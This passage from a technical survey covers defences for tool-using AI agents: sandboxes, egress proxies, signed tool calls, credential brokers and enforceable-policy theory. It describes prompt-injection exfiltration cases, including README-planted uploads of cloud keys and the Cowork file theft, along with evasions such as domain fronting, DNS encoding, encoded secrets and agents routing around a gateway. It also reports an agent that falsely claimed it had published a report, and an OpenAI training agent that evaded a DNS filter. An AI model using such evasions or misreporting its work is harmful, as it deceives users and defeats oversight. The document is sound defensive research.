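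The paper is also inconsistent about when AgentKernel acts. It formally states that a forbidden call can't happen, but it describes a mechanism that monitors the tool's processes and "pauses violating processes immediately". If the pause comes after a file has been deleted, AgentKernel has the same weakness as AgentSentinel. An eBPF program at a security hook could refuse the deletion beforehand, so the formal claim is achievable, but only with hooks of that kind.

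Unlike a fixed sandbox, AgentKernel can give different rights to different calls. The call that deploys the developer's program could have her credentials and the cloud provider's address, while the call that uploads the status report has neither. Then the README's instruction would fail even though the agent legitimately uses the keys elsewhere in the same session. But the deployment script could copy the keys into the repository, where the reporting script is allowed to read them. AgentKernel's labels follow items in the agent's memory, and a file that a script writes to disk may not have a label.

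## Can intercepting network traffic stop data from leaving?

A script that has read the developer's cloud credentials still has to send them off the machine. An egress proxy outside the sandbox can refuse every connection to an address that isn't on its allowlist, whatever the script has read. Anthropic concludes from its February phishing exercise that only such a block, together with keeping the credentials file out of reach, works when the user pastes in the attacker's prompt. The network block works only if all traffic goes through the proxy and the data is bound for an address that the proxy refuses.

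### Getting all traffic through the proxy

In the simplest arrangement, the harness sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, and programs that read them send their web requests to the proxy. Many tools read these variables, but nothing forces a program to do so, so the proxy is only advisory on a machine with an ordinary network connection. `report.py` could connect directly, either because an attacker wanted it to or because it uses a library that ignores the variables.

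Programs can't bypass the proxy if the sandbox has no other route to the network. A program that ignores the proxy setting then fails to connect. According to Anthropic's documentation, the domain rules of Claude Code's proxy apply to every program that a sandboxed command starts. Relying on a setting also breaks some harmless programs, such as certain database clients, that can't use a web proxy.

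Trapping the system calls that open connections, as Sandlock does, avoids this problem because the program needs no proxy settings. But a trap covers only the calls its designers anticipated, so NVIDIA's OpenShell uses both a trap and a sandbox with no network route of its own.

### OpenShell's broker, supervisor and outer fence

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of OpenShell that handle network requests. A small unprivileged process called the broker runs inside the sandbox and starts the agent as its child process. The supervisor runs in a separate environment, such as a second container, where it holds the policy and the real credentials. An outer fence blocks all of the sandbox's network paths except the channel to its supervisor.

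According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the product's technical overview, a request from `report.py` to the reporting service goes through these steps:

1. The script makes a system call to open a connection, and a seccomp filter refers the call to the broker.
2. The broker identifies the calling program from the kernel's process records, without relying on a name that the program supplies.
3. It forwards the request to the supervisor over an authenticated channel.
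4. The supervisor checks the request against the policy and adds any credentials that the policy allows.
5. If it approves the request, the supervisor opens the real connection itself and relays the data.

As with Sandlock, the script can't redirect the connection by changing the address in its memory after the check.

The broker runs on the agent's side of the boundary, so NVIDIA doesn't let it make policy decisions. An agent that took over the broker could forge requests and misreport which program was making them, so rules that depend on the program would fail. But the agent would still have no other route out, and the supervisor would refuse any host that the policy doesn't list for any program.

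How strongly OpenShell restricts network access depends on where it runs. With Docker, the sandbox's container has networking switched off, and a virtual machine has no network device. On Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, the restriction is a set of network rules. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* tells operators to verify that their cluster's network software enforces those rules, since some installations may accept them without enforcing them.

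If the supervisor disconnects, the broker freezes the agent so that it doesn't run unchecked. The runtime then ends the workload unless the connection recovers in time.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside every sandbox workload. Moving it out prevents an agent with full control of its own container from reading the credentials or editing the policy. But with ordinary containers, the agent and the supervisor still share the host's kernel. Airlock puts them in separate virtual machines that the processor protects from each other and from the host. On a prototype board that imitates the required hardware, this reduced the throughput of the channel between them by 51–70%. Airlock is meant to enforce the network policy even if the agent controls its whole virtual machine, but Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorised remote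 services from the guarantee.

### What a proxy can read

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. A proxy that doesn't decrypt this traffic can usually detect the host name, the network address and roughly how much data passes, but it can't read the page requested, the login used or the contents.

Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt TLS traffic. It allows or blocks each connection based on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could use domain fronting to reach a host that isn't on the list of permitted hosts. In domain fronting, a program names a permitted host when it sets up the connection and a different host inside the encrypted request. This can work if the same servers handle both hosts. Users who need a stronger guarantee can substitute their own proxy that decrypts the traffic.

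A proxy decrypts traffic by presenting the program with its own certificate for the site. It then reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Programs in the sandbox have to trust the authority that issues these certificates. OpenShell creates one for each sandbox and decrypts by default. It can then require the host named in the request to match the connection's destination, which prevents ordinary domain fronting. It can also give the agent a placeholder credential and insert the real one in outgoing requests. Some services require the program to present its own certificate. The operator has to exempt these services from decryption, and the proxy then relays their traffic without reading it.

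If an OpenShell policy lists only a host and port, the agent can use any function of the service there, even if its traffic is decrypted. The operator can add rules for individual requests, as in a Red Hat example that lets an agent read a public page but not delete anything on the same host. By default, though, OpenShell only logs violations of these rules and forwards the requests anyway. NVIDIA recommends this setting, `audit`, for testing whether the rules fit the traffic. A rule against deletion is advisory until the operator changes the setting to `enforce`, even though every request passes through the supervisor.

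### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a host, it usually looks up the host's address in the domain name system (DNS), and the lookup itself can carry data. If `report.py` looks up a name that contains an encoded secret and ends in a domain the attacker owns, ordinary DNS servers pass the query to the attacker's server. The script never connects to the attacker's site, so a rule about connections doesn't apply. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on name lookups and queried an outside chatbot.

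The address that a permitted host name resolves to also matters. An attacker who controls the name can point it to an internal address, such as that of the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials, while the name remains on the list.

OpenShell therefore traps name lookups along with connections and sends both to the supervisor. The supervisor resolves each name itself and rejects internal addresses that the policy hasn't declared. It blocks the address range that cloud credential services commonly use, even if the policy permits it.

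### How files left Cowork through an approved address

Claude Cowork's proxy had a list of permitted destinations, which included `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without Anthropic's service. A third party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use this entry to steal files.

In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The virtual machine worked as designed, and the proxy allowed the upload after checking its destination, so the files arrived in the attacker's account.

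Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

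A proxy inside the virtual machine is on the agent's side of the boundary, so code that gained full control of the machine might tamper with it. Anthropic doesn't discuss this disadvantage. For its own checks, OpenShell moved its supervisor in the opposite direction, away from the agent.

Anthropic now regards each entry on the allowlist as a grant of every function the agent can reach at that address, where it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Permitting `api.anthropic.com` had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. By the same reasoning, permitting a code-hosting site may let an agent publish to a stranger's repository as well as download from the company's. Anthropic also draws a lesson about software that a company writes for itself, because its hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp filters held while its custom proxy failed.

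### An experiment with a guard, a sandbox and a mediator

The token check works because a Cowork session has only one legitimate account. In the README example, however, the script can use the company's own login to upload data to the company's own reporting service, so the destination and account are both correct and only the uploaded contents are wrong.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a very similar situation. They gave a coding agent small tasks in a repository, some of which included an injected instruction in a README, a script or another file. Each run had a new fake secret in its `.env` file. The agent could send web requests to an approved service and an unapproved one, both on the test machine. It was allowed to read the secret, so the experiment tested whether the secret would leave.

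The experiment had four components:

- The guard examined each proposed tool call. It refused writes to protected files and requests to the unapproved service, but it ignored the contents of requests to the approved one.
- The sandbox was a container with no network access and with the protected files mounted read-only.
- The mediator ran on the host and sent the web requests that the guard had approved, because the sandbox could not.
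- The observer compared the files before and after each run and read what the two services had received. It did not rely on the controls' own logs.

Singh and Srinivasa counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either service, if a protected file changed, or if the unapproved service received anything. The first cohort of 110 runs used seven attack tasks and four ordinary ones, and the second cohort of 300 runs used 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones. Every task ran twice under each of five configurations.

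| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first cohort | Ordinary runs completed, first cohort | Harmful attack runs, second cohort | Ordinary runs completed, second cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B0:** no controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| **B1:** guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| **B2:** sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| **B3:** guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
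| **B4:** B3 with a check on contents | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

With the sandbox alone, no runs were harmful, but every ordinary task that needed the network failed. The completion rates of 75% and 50% therefore depend on how many such tasks the researchers included and don't estimate what share of tasks would fail in normal work.

Adding the mediator restored all the legitimate uploads but also let the secrets out. In the second cohort, the guard alone allowed four leaks and two changes to protected files. With all three controls, the sandbox prevented the file changes, but four leaks remained because the mediator delivered whatever the guard approved. The guard had received the contents of those requests, so a stricter rule could have examined them.

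In the first cohort, the agent completed the user's task in every attack run, including the 11 harmful ones, so a developer who checked only task completion would have had no reason to suspect a leak. In the second cohort, completion under attack fell from 29 of 36 runs without controls to 23 of 36 under B4. This drop is hard to interpret because some tasks counted as complete only if the agent changed a protected file, which the controls were supposed to prevent.

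These results come from a single small model with about eight billion parameters, running locally. Singh and Srinivasa wrote the tasks themselves, had explored them beforehand, and did not adapt the attacks to the defences. Some attacks never worked even without controls, so their failure under the sandbox is little evidence that the sandbox stopped them. The researchers calculate that seeing no harm in 36 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 8% on these tasks. The experiment shows convincingly that an approved channel can carry a secret past all three controls, but not how often this would happen with a stronger model or a determined attacker.

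### Checking the contents

The check in configuration B4 recorded the longer lines of `.env` at the start of the run and refused any web request that contained one of them in full. It stopped both remaining leaks in the first cohort without blocking a legitimate upload.

In the second cohort, the agent sent only part of a recorded line, the secret value without the label in front of it, so the check found no match. Both leaks came from the same task. The injected text asked for an "environment fingerprint", and the agent left out the label without being told to avoid the check. A check of this kind can therefore fail even when nobody is trying to evade it.

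In a separate study of 72 runs, encoded secrets also got past the line check. Elsewhere in that study, the researchers' own observer missed three encoded leaks, which they found only by decoding the messages afterwards. The researchers had planted the secret and knew what to look for, so a filter in an ordinary company would probably miss more.

The 72-run study also tested a rule that ignored the contents and refused all web requests and shell commands once the agent had read `.env`. ClawLess similarly forbids an agent to write to a socket after reading a sensitive file. Under the study's rule, no attack caused observed harm, but in the ordinary version of the upload task the rule refused all ten attempts to use the web or the shell after the read. At least four of these only encoded a public file. A more precise rule would need information-flow tracking to follow the secret through the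 agent's work.

### The same leak with SafeAgents and OpenShell

Singh and Srinivasa had written their own simple guard, so they repeated the test with existing products. SafeAgents inspects the tool calls that a model returns, using a scanner and a judge model, which in this test was the same local model that ran the agent. OpenShell supplied the sandbox, with a policy that denied all network access. The researchers still used their own mediator, so the test did not measure the quality of OpenShell's supervisor.

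Of 80 planned runs, 68 produced a valid result:

| | Harmful runs among valid attack runs | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| **No restrictions** | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| **SafeAgents** | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| **OpenShell** | 0 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| **Both, without the mediator** | 0 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| **Both, with the mediator** | 2 of 7 | 4 of 4 |

In the two harmful runs with the mediator, the approved service received an encoded copy of the entire `.env` file. The scanner hadn't referred either request to the judge.

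The other 12 runs failed because the judge did not return a readable verdict. SafeAgents blocked the calls as a precaution, and the researchers left the runs unscored. When they replayed the judge's inputs, the same 12 cases used up the 256-token output limit before producing an answer. With a limit of 2,048, the judge chose to block in all 18 cases that had reached it. The missing runs could change the comparison considerably. If all had been harmful, the figures would be 8 of 12 for SafeAgents, 3 of 12 for both products without the mediator, and 7 of 12 with it.

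### Permitting one message

A rule can also define what may leave instead of trying to recognise secrets. Singh and Srinivasa gave the mediator a "publication contract" for a single status report. The contract permitted one service, one path and four exact texts. The texts were `status=ok` alone and `status=ok` followed by an encoded copy of a fixed public file, each with or without a final line break.

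In a 12-run test, the contract stopped both attacks but also refused both legitimate reports. The agent had written a line break as a backslash and the letter "n", as the README displayed it, while the contract required an actual line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent did not try again and claimed in its summary that it had published the report.

The researchers then wrote a normalised contract, which converts harmless variations in line breaks to a standard form before checking the message. It also decodes any attachment and compares the result byte for byte with the public file. In four further runs, the contract stopped both attacks and delivered both legitimate reports. The researchers prove that it accepts only the permitted message in its permitted forms. The practical evidence is weaker, because they designed the contract after studying the earlier failures and tested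 it on the same pair of tasks.

An operator can often list the permitted destination hosts before the agent starts. Authorising a payload requires knowing what a legitimate message looks like, and how well this works depends on how exactly the rule can describe that message. The normalised contract could separate the legitimate reports from the attacks because it had only one message to permit.

If the developer's status report contained only a pass or a fail and the number of tests, it could have a similar contract, and the mediator could check each field and refuse everything else. But a free-text comment could leak a set of cloud keys in a few dozen characters, and no list of forbidden strings covers every way to write them. The developer can remove the comment, have a person or a model judge it, or make sure that no process that can write it can also read the keys.

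## What does a signed tool call prove?

The reporting service in the README example accepts uploads from any process that has the company's login. An authenticated execution layer carries out a tool call only if the call includes cryptographic proof of who authorised it and under which policy. Researchers tried this approach on system calls about twenty years before anyone applied it to agents.

### Authenticated system calls

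*Authenticated System Calls* (Rajagopalan, Hiltunen and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to limit the damage when an attacker takes over a running program, for example through a memory bug. The method uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short string computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check a message by recomputing the code and comparing it with the one supplied. Finding the right code for a changed message is infeasible without the key.

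Before the program first runs, a trusted installer analyses its compiled code and works out a policy for each system call. For one call to `fcntl`, which changes the settings of an open file, the policy permits the call only if it comes from a particular place in the program and one argument equals 2. The installer encodes the policy as a string of bytes and computes the MAC. It then rewrites the program so that the call passes two extra arguments, a description of the policy and the MAC.

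When the program makes the call, the kernel builds the same string from what it received and recomputes the code. If the two codes match, the kernel carries out the call. Otherwise it kills the process and alerts the administrator. It also blocks calls that have no code. The program carries its own policy but never has the key, so an attacker inside the program can't write a new policy. The check slowed ten test programs by between 0.06% and 3.24%.

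An attacker can still make any call that the program already contains. In the prototype, a compromised program could even use authenticated calls from other programs on the machine, because the codes didn't identify the program they belonged to. Rajagopalan and colleagues proposed preventing this by also checking the order of the calls.

The analysis could determine only 30–40% of the arguments in advance, since programs take many values from users or files while they run. An agent's tool calls consist almost entirely of such values. An installer can't compute codes for them beforehand, so something has to sign each call while the agent is working.

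### One signed call

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, bring the idea to agents. (Mohan Rajagopalan is the first author of both papers.) They express a call as

Invocation = (Args, Policy, MAC), where MAC = Sign(*K*, Args || Policy).

*K* is the key and || joins two pieces of data. Before the tool runs, a policy enforcement point on the receiving side checks the signature, then confirms that the policy is the one the signature covers, and finally evaluates whether that policy permits the call.

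The formula is a simplification. It names neither the tool nor the user, and a second copy of a call would look exactly like the first. The full protocol therefore also signs the operation and the session's details, including a number that rises with every call. A signed upload of the developer's status report might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "tool": "publish_status",
  "args": {"service": "status.example.com", "text": "212 tests passed"},
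  "user": "dev-17",
  "session": "s-204",
  "nonce": "9f3c61d2",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T14:05:00Z",
  "policy": "status-report-v3"
}
```

The nonce is a random value used only once. Before signing, the signer puts the fields into a standard order and format. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) explain in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that without this standard encoding, two versions of the same request could produce different codes, and it might be unclear which request the signer had authorised.

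| What happens to the call | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| A script changes `text` after the signing | Rejects the call, because the signature no longer matches |
| A script sends the same call twice | Rejects the second copy, because it has already received that nonce |
| A script sends the call an hour late | Rejects the call, because it has expired |
| A script substitutes the name of a looser policy | Rejects the call, because the signature covers the policy's name |
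| The model puts the cloud keys in `text` before the signing | Accepts the call, if the policy allows free text |

The fourth row holds only if nobody can edit the policy and keep its name. Rajagopalan and Rao rely on a trusted policy store to ensure this. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández instead derive the policy's identifier from its text and version, so any edit produces a new identifier.

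A signature cannot help with the case in the last row, where the call is harmful but the fields are intact and the signer had the authority to send them. Rajagopalan and Rao accept this limit. Their protocol enforces whatever policy the organisation supplies, and they leave detecting malicious code to other tools.

### Combining policies and proving earlier steps

Several policies may apply to one call, for instance the company's, the team's and the reporting service's. Rajagopalan and Rao combine them only by intersection. For two policies with allowed resources *R*₁ and *R*₂ and denied resources *D*₁ and *D*₂, the result is

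*R*′ = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ and *D*′ = *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂,

and the tighter of any two numerical limits applies. If the company allows uploads of up to 1 MB to ten services, and the team allows uploads of up to 10 KB to two of them, the agent may send 10 KB to those two. Adding a policy can therefore never give an agent more rights, and the same rule limits what an agent can pass on to a sub-agent. But a missing policy counts as no restriction, so an administrator who forgets to attach the team's policy leaves the agent with the company's wider limits.

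A policy can also require an attestation, which is a signed statement that an earlier step took place. In the paper's example, a finance agent may e-mail a report only with proof that the reporting step has finished, and that step requires proof that the analysis has finished. The developer's company could require an attestation from the test runner before any status report goes out. This would stop the model from reporting on tests it had never run, but the model could still weaken the tests before running them, because the attestation shows only that the runner finished.

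### Who holds the key?

With authenticated system calls, the key stays in the kernel. But an agent's calls must be signed while the agent runs, so the running system must be able to use the key. Rajagopalan and Rao give every agent and tool its own key pair and replace the keys each session, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

If the key is in the harness's memory or in a file that `report.py` can read, the script can sign its own upload. The verifier cannot distinguish that upload from one the harness has checked, so the signature proves only that something in the runtime requested the upload.

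Moving the key into a separate signing process prevents its theft but may change little else. If the signer accepts any request from the runtime, the script can get its upload signed without touching the key, and the signer becomes another confused deputy. The signature proves more if the signer makes its own check, such as showing the exact text on the developer's phone and waiting for her consent. Even then, as Liu (2026) points out in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a valid code doesn't show that a person genuinely reviewed the request.

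The type of key determines what an outsider can conclude later. Both sides share the secret key used to make a MAC, so the verifier could have produced the code itself. With a digital signature, the signer keeps a private key and the verifier needs only a public one. Rajagopalan and Rao write "MAC" for both, but their claim that callers can't later deny their requests requires digital signatures. They also timed digital signatures, and signing took about 0.1 milliseconds. A digital signature identifies a key rather than a person, so a developer whose agent held the key could reasonably say that she never asked for the upload.

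### Can an attacker corrupt the enforcement point?

The proofs in *Authenticated Workflows* assume that an attacker can control the application's code but can't bypass the framework's functions or change the enforcement point's memory. Rajagopalan and Rao compare this with the usual assumption that applications can't alter the operating system's kernel.

The comparison fails for their default set-up, where the enforcement points run as a library inside the agent's process and are as exposed as any other in-process guard. They specify deployments in which the framework is immutable, but read-only files don't prevent Python code from replacing a function in memory. For the same reason, their proof that one compromised enforcement point leaves the others intact fails when several share a process.

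The design is stronger when a call goes to a remote tool, because a second enforcement point there verifies the call again. An attacker who has corrupted the first enforcement point can then do only what the available keys and policies allow. Local commands get no second check, and when a script such as `report.py` requests files or connections, those requests are unsigned. For generated code, the paper suggests scanning for dangerous functions such as `os.system` before execution, which has much the same weakness as a list of forbidden commands.

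Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and raised no false alarms. The cases repeat 18 variants of 11 attack patterns across frameworks and configurations, so there are far fewer than 174 distinct attacks. The paper credits the policy, not the cryptography, with stopping ten of the 11 patterns. In its main example, the file tool rejects a validly signed request because the policy forbids any path containing "credential", but this rule would allow a request for a copy of the file whose path didn't contain that word.

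The tests therefore mostly show that a policy can stop an action it forbids. They reveal little about false alarms in ordinary work, because the paper groups all the tests by attack. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the paper's appendix presents the company's software as the implementation, so he has a commercial interest in the result.

### A gateway on another machine

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the check to a host the agent has no credentials for. A gateway on that host keeps the policy and the users' keys, and it verifies signatures on users' messages rather than on tool calls. When the developer sends a request, her software signs her user name, the session, a fingerprint of the text, a nonce and the time. By default, the gateway rejects a message whose time is more than 300 seconds off. Multiple copies of the gateway must share one list of used nonces, or an attacker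 can replay a message to a copy that hasn't received it.

Each tool call then has to quote the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the policy for whoever sent it. If a guest in a shared chat writes that the owner has approved a deletion, the gateway still applies the guest's policy. In a test on nine scenarios from real agent incidents, the full design blocked all nine. A version without user identity blocked four, because it couldn't distinguish the owner from a stranger using the same tool. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the comparison tests the user identity component, not a competitor's product.

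Checking the user's identity doesn't stop the upload in the README example, because the upload has the developer's own authority. Kodathala acknowledges that only the rules on arguments and frequency limit such an injection. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee's software would have signed the attacker's prompt along with everything else she pasted in.

Kodathala also ran eight attack scenarios against 15 models. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and with the gateway no attack reached its tool. The test gave every caller a non-owner's role and reserved the dangerous tools for owners, so, as Kodathala says, the blocking follows directly from the policy. In a banking test, the gateway used a list of known payees to block all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new.

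The most important finding is that a model can bypass the gateway without any malicious code. When the gateway was connected to two existing agent runtimes whose built-in shell, file and web tools remained on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. In its default mode, the gateway also only returns a verdict and leaves the runtime to perform the action, so a hostile runtime could ignore a refusal. Kodathala offers a program that looks for overlapping tools, a network whose only exit is the gateway, and a credential broker, but the operator is responsible for all three.

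### What the block rates measure

The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call against a written policy before the call runs, then signs a record of the decision. The signature documents the check and doesn't authorise the call. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) tested the system in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Under a permissive policy, people who tried to manipulate the model succeeded 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. *APort Vault* (2026), a follow-up, adds that all 879 were on the contest's fifth level and that nobody claimed the prize.

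If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 879 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. They probably weren't independent, because one contestant may have tried the same idea many times. The more basic problem is that the comparison changes the policy. It shows that persuading a model is useless if the policy forbids the action, but it doesn't measure how much legitimate work the restrictive policy would also have blocked.

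Liu defined eight invariants, conditions that must hold for every tool call regardless of what the model has inferred. Under these invariants, a tool's description can't grant authority, and an approval has no effect without a matching grant. The grant must match the resource the tool will actually open, not the one the caller names. Each approval works only once and only for the request it was given for. Liu built the invariants into two separate systems, a runtime called HCP and a gateway, and ran live models under both.

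Across 1,012 calls, every decision matched the grants. Only ten of those calls would have advanced an attacker's goal, seven under the gateway and three under HCP, and the systems blocked all ten. One of the two models never attempted an attack. These results are therefore good evidence that the code applies its grants correctly, but weak evidence of how the systems would handle determined attackers.

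The grants also matched the tasks unusually well, because Liu took them from the benchmark's own solutions, which list the changes each task requires. No company has such a list for its future work. Even so, the two systems refused 40 calls unrelated to an attack. In 13 sessions, the user's task failed even though the same model had completed it without controls, but some of those failures may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

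### Identity, request and execution

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove that its agent is allowed to make a purchase without telling the seller its spending limit. Such a proof shows a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use these proofs for authorisation. The verifier receives the agent's public identifier, the policy's identifier, a nonce, a time, and fingerprints of the request and its context. The agent keeps its key, the request's details and any private attributes secret, and proves that they match the fingerprints and satisfy the policy. Their prototype implements only part of the scheme and omits the context.

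The developer's status report contains nothing to hide from the service that receives it, so the proof would add little. The paper's analysis of what an authorisation covers is more widely useful. Identity binding connects a request to an agent, and request binding connects the authorisation to one action. Execution binding would guarantee that the authorised action is the one that takes place. Neither of the other two provides this guarantee, so Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat execution binding as an open problem.

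A signature on `python report.py` covers only the text of the command. If the model rewrites the script after the command is signed, the signature remains valid but a different program runs, which is a check-to-use race. Adding a fingerprint of the script to what is signed would cover the script's text, but not the libraries it loads or the data it reads. Tying a signature to what actually runs is much easier for a request to a remote service, provided that the service acts on exactly the bytes it verified.

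### Comparing the call with the task

A valid signature does not show whether the user's task called for the action. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *Beyond OAuth*. Users usually let an application act on a web service through OAuth, which grants a permission such as "make transfers" without fixing the amount or the recipient.

In the PAuth system, the user's task goes to every service involved. Each service uses a language model once to translate the task into the call it should expect. If the task is to pay a quarter of the user's Citi balance from her Chase account, Chase expects a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter the figure on the way. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about a payment of $101.

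In a benchmark that the researchers built, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 harmful calls, which changed a value, used a different tool or skipped a condition. The design assumes that the task is unambiguous, that the model translates it correctly and that the user reads it carefully before submitting it. The last assumption rules out the phishing exercise. Status reports would probably also be difficult, because a formula can give the amount of a payment but not the wording of a comment that the model has yet to write.

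### Credential brokering

When the developer asks the agent to deploy her program, it needs to use her cloud credentials, but it doesn't need to have them. A credential broker outside the sandbox can attach them once it has approved the request:

1. The deployment script sends its request with a placeholder, such as `CLOUD_KEY`, where the key belongs.
2. The broker checks the user, the action and the destination against the policy.
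3. If the policy permits the request, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request to the cloud provider.
4. The broker passes the provider's answer back to the script.

Kodathala's gateway and OpenShell's supervisor can both work this way. CapSeal, another broker that Liu describes, also ties the use of a secret to a session and a limited set of requests. Kodathala considers brokering the strongest of the three protections against bypass, because a tool that avoids the gateway has no secret to use. Brokering also defeats the README's instruction, because `report.py` can upload only the word `CLOUD_KEY` if the real keys are nowhere in the sandbox.

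The broker has to send each secret only to a preset destination. Otherwise the script could address a request to an attacker's server, and the broker would deliver the key. The broker should also either refuse requests that create new credentials or remove those credentials from the response. An agent can still do harm through an approved request, such as deleting a database with a key it has never read.

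The same method can protect other data if the agent doesn't need to read it. In tests with real MCP servers, Liu gave the agent a handle, a reference it could pass to a permitted tool without receiving the contents. Grants on individual calls had let the agent copy a secret into a message to a permitted destination. Handles prevented this unless the agent already knew the secret or nobody had labelled it correctly. A stricter rule refused outside messages after any sensitive read. This also stopped the agent from sending a secret it already knew, but it blocked unrelated notes too.

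### When a signature requirement enforces

An authenticated execution layer enforces its policy only if the resource itself rejects calls that lack the required proof. Authenticated system calls meet this condition because the kernel controls the files and rejects any call without a valid authentication code.

The developer's cloud account can meet it too. The provider rejects requests without a valid key, so if only the broker has one, a script gains nothing by going around the broker. The reporting service might not meet it. Suppose the company introduces signed calls but the service still accepts the old login, which the harness keeps in its environment. `report.py` can then make unsigned calls with that login until the company revokes it or the service stops accepting it.

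A gateway can verify signatures for services that can't, but only if the sandbox has no other route to those services. Files on the laptop are harder to protect, because an ordinary kernel doesn't check for a signature before opening a file. For those files, a signing layer in the harness is advisory, and only a sandbox can block the script.

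## Which rules can a runtime monitor enforce, and who writes them?

A kernel, an egress proxy and a signature verifier apply whatever policy they are given, including its mistakes. Some policies, however well written, are also impossible for a monitor to enforce by watching a program run.

### Safety properties

Schneider (2000) worked out in *Enforceable Security Policies* which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps one at a time and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls, kernels and reference monitors work this way. The analysis also covers a harness that refuses a tool call and returns an error, because Schneider treats replacing a forbidden step with a permitted one as essentially the same as stopping the program.

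Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done, but not of what it will do next or would have done with different input. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. A set Γ of permitted runs is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ.

Here σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run, and τ is any continuation. In words, every forbidden run reaches a point after which nothing the program does can make it acceptable.

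"After reading the credentials file, the agent makes no network requests" is a safety property, because the first request after the read violates it, whatever the agent does later. Schneider gives almost the same example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce it, "no file read yet" and "file read".

The rule "the agent eventually deletes every temporary cloud key it creates" is not a safety property. The agent could always delete a key later, so the monitor can never declare a violation. The monitor could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on creating keys, but that would also stop runs that the original policy allowed.

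### Actions a monitor can delay, add or only observe

A deadline turns the rule about keys into a safety property. If the agent must delete each key within an hour, nothing can repair a run in which a key remains after the hour. But a monitor can't enforce the rule by refusing actions, because it can't stop the hour from passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a policy only if it can prevent the step that causes each violation. For example, it can forbid logins for three time units after a failure, because it controls logins. It can't guarantee that a delivery follows every request within three time units, because when the time runs out there is no action for it to refuse.

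The rules a monitor can enforce on an agent depend on where the monitor runs. A kernel monitor can block a script's system calls, but a guard in the harness can't.

*What Can Be Enforced?* compares agent guards with the edit automaton, a monitor that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied in 2005. An edit automaton can suppress an action and insert it later. It can therefore enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which isn't a safety property, by holding each payment until the program issues the confirmation. A guard that has to decide before an irreversible payment can't do this. It may allow a payment that is never confirmed, or block one that would have been.

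Holding actions back is awkward with agents because the model usually needs the result of one call to propose the next. To hold back a payment, for example, the harness would have to return a fake receipt. File changes are easier to hold back because a script can continue with a changed copy while the original stays as it was. Sandlock does roughly this by keeping file changes in a separate layer. A monitor that can insert actions could also solve the problem of the forgotten key by deleting the key before the deadline, if the monitor has its own login to the cloud account.

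### Theorems for agents that use tools

*What Can Be Enforced?* proves its first result for a gate that decides on each tool call before the call takes irreversible effect. The proof assumes that the gate always correctly answers questions such as whether an e-mail contains personal information, and that a blocked call has no outside effect. The gate must stop every violation and never alter a run that complies. Under these conditions, a policy that permits at least one run is enforceable if and only if it is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which histories are still acceptable.

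That memory consists of a fixed number of states, a few stored values, and counters, including one for each recipient or other key. A gate with this memory can enforce a daily limit on payments to any one recipient or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, but not the rule about payments and confirmations. Letting the gate substitute a safer call doesn't make more policies enforceable, although it may save some useful work.

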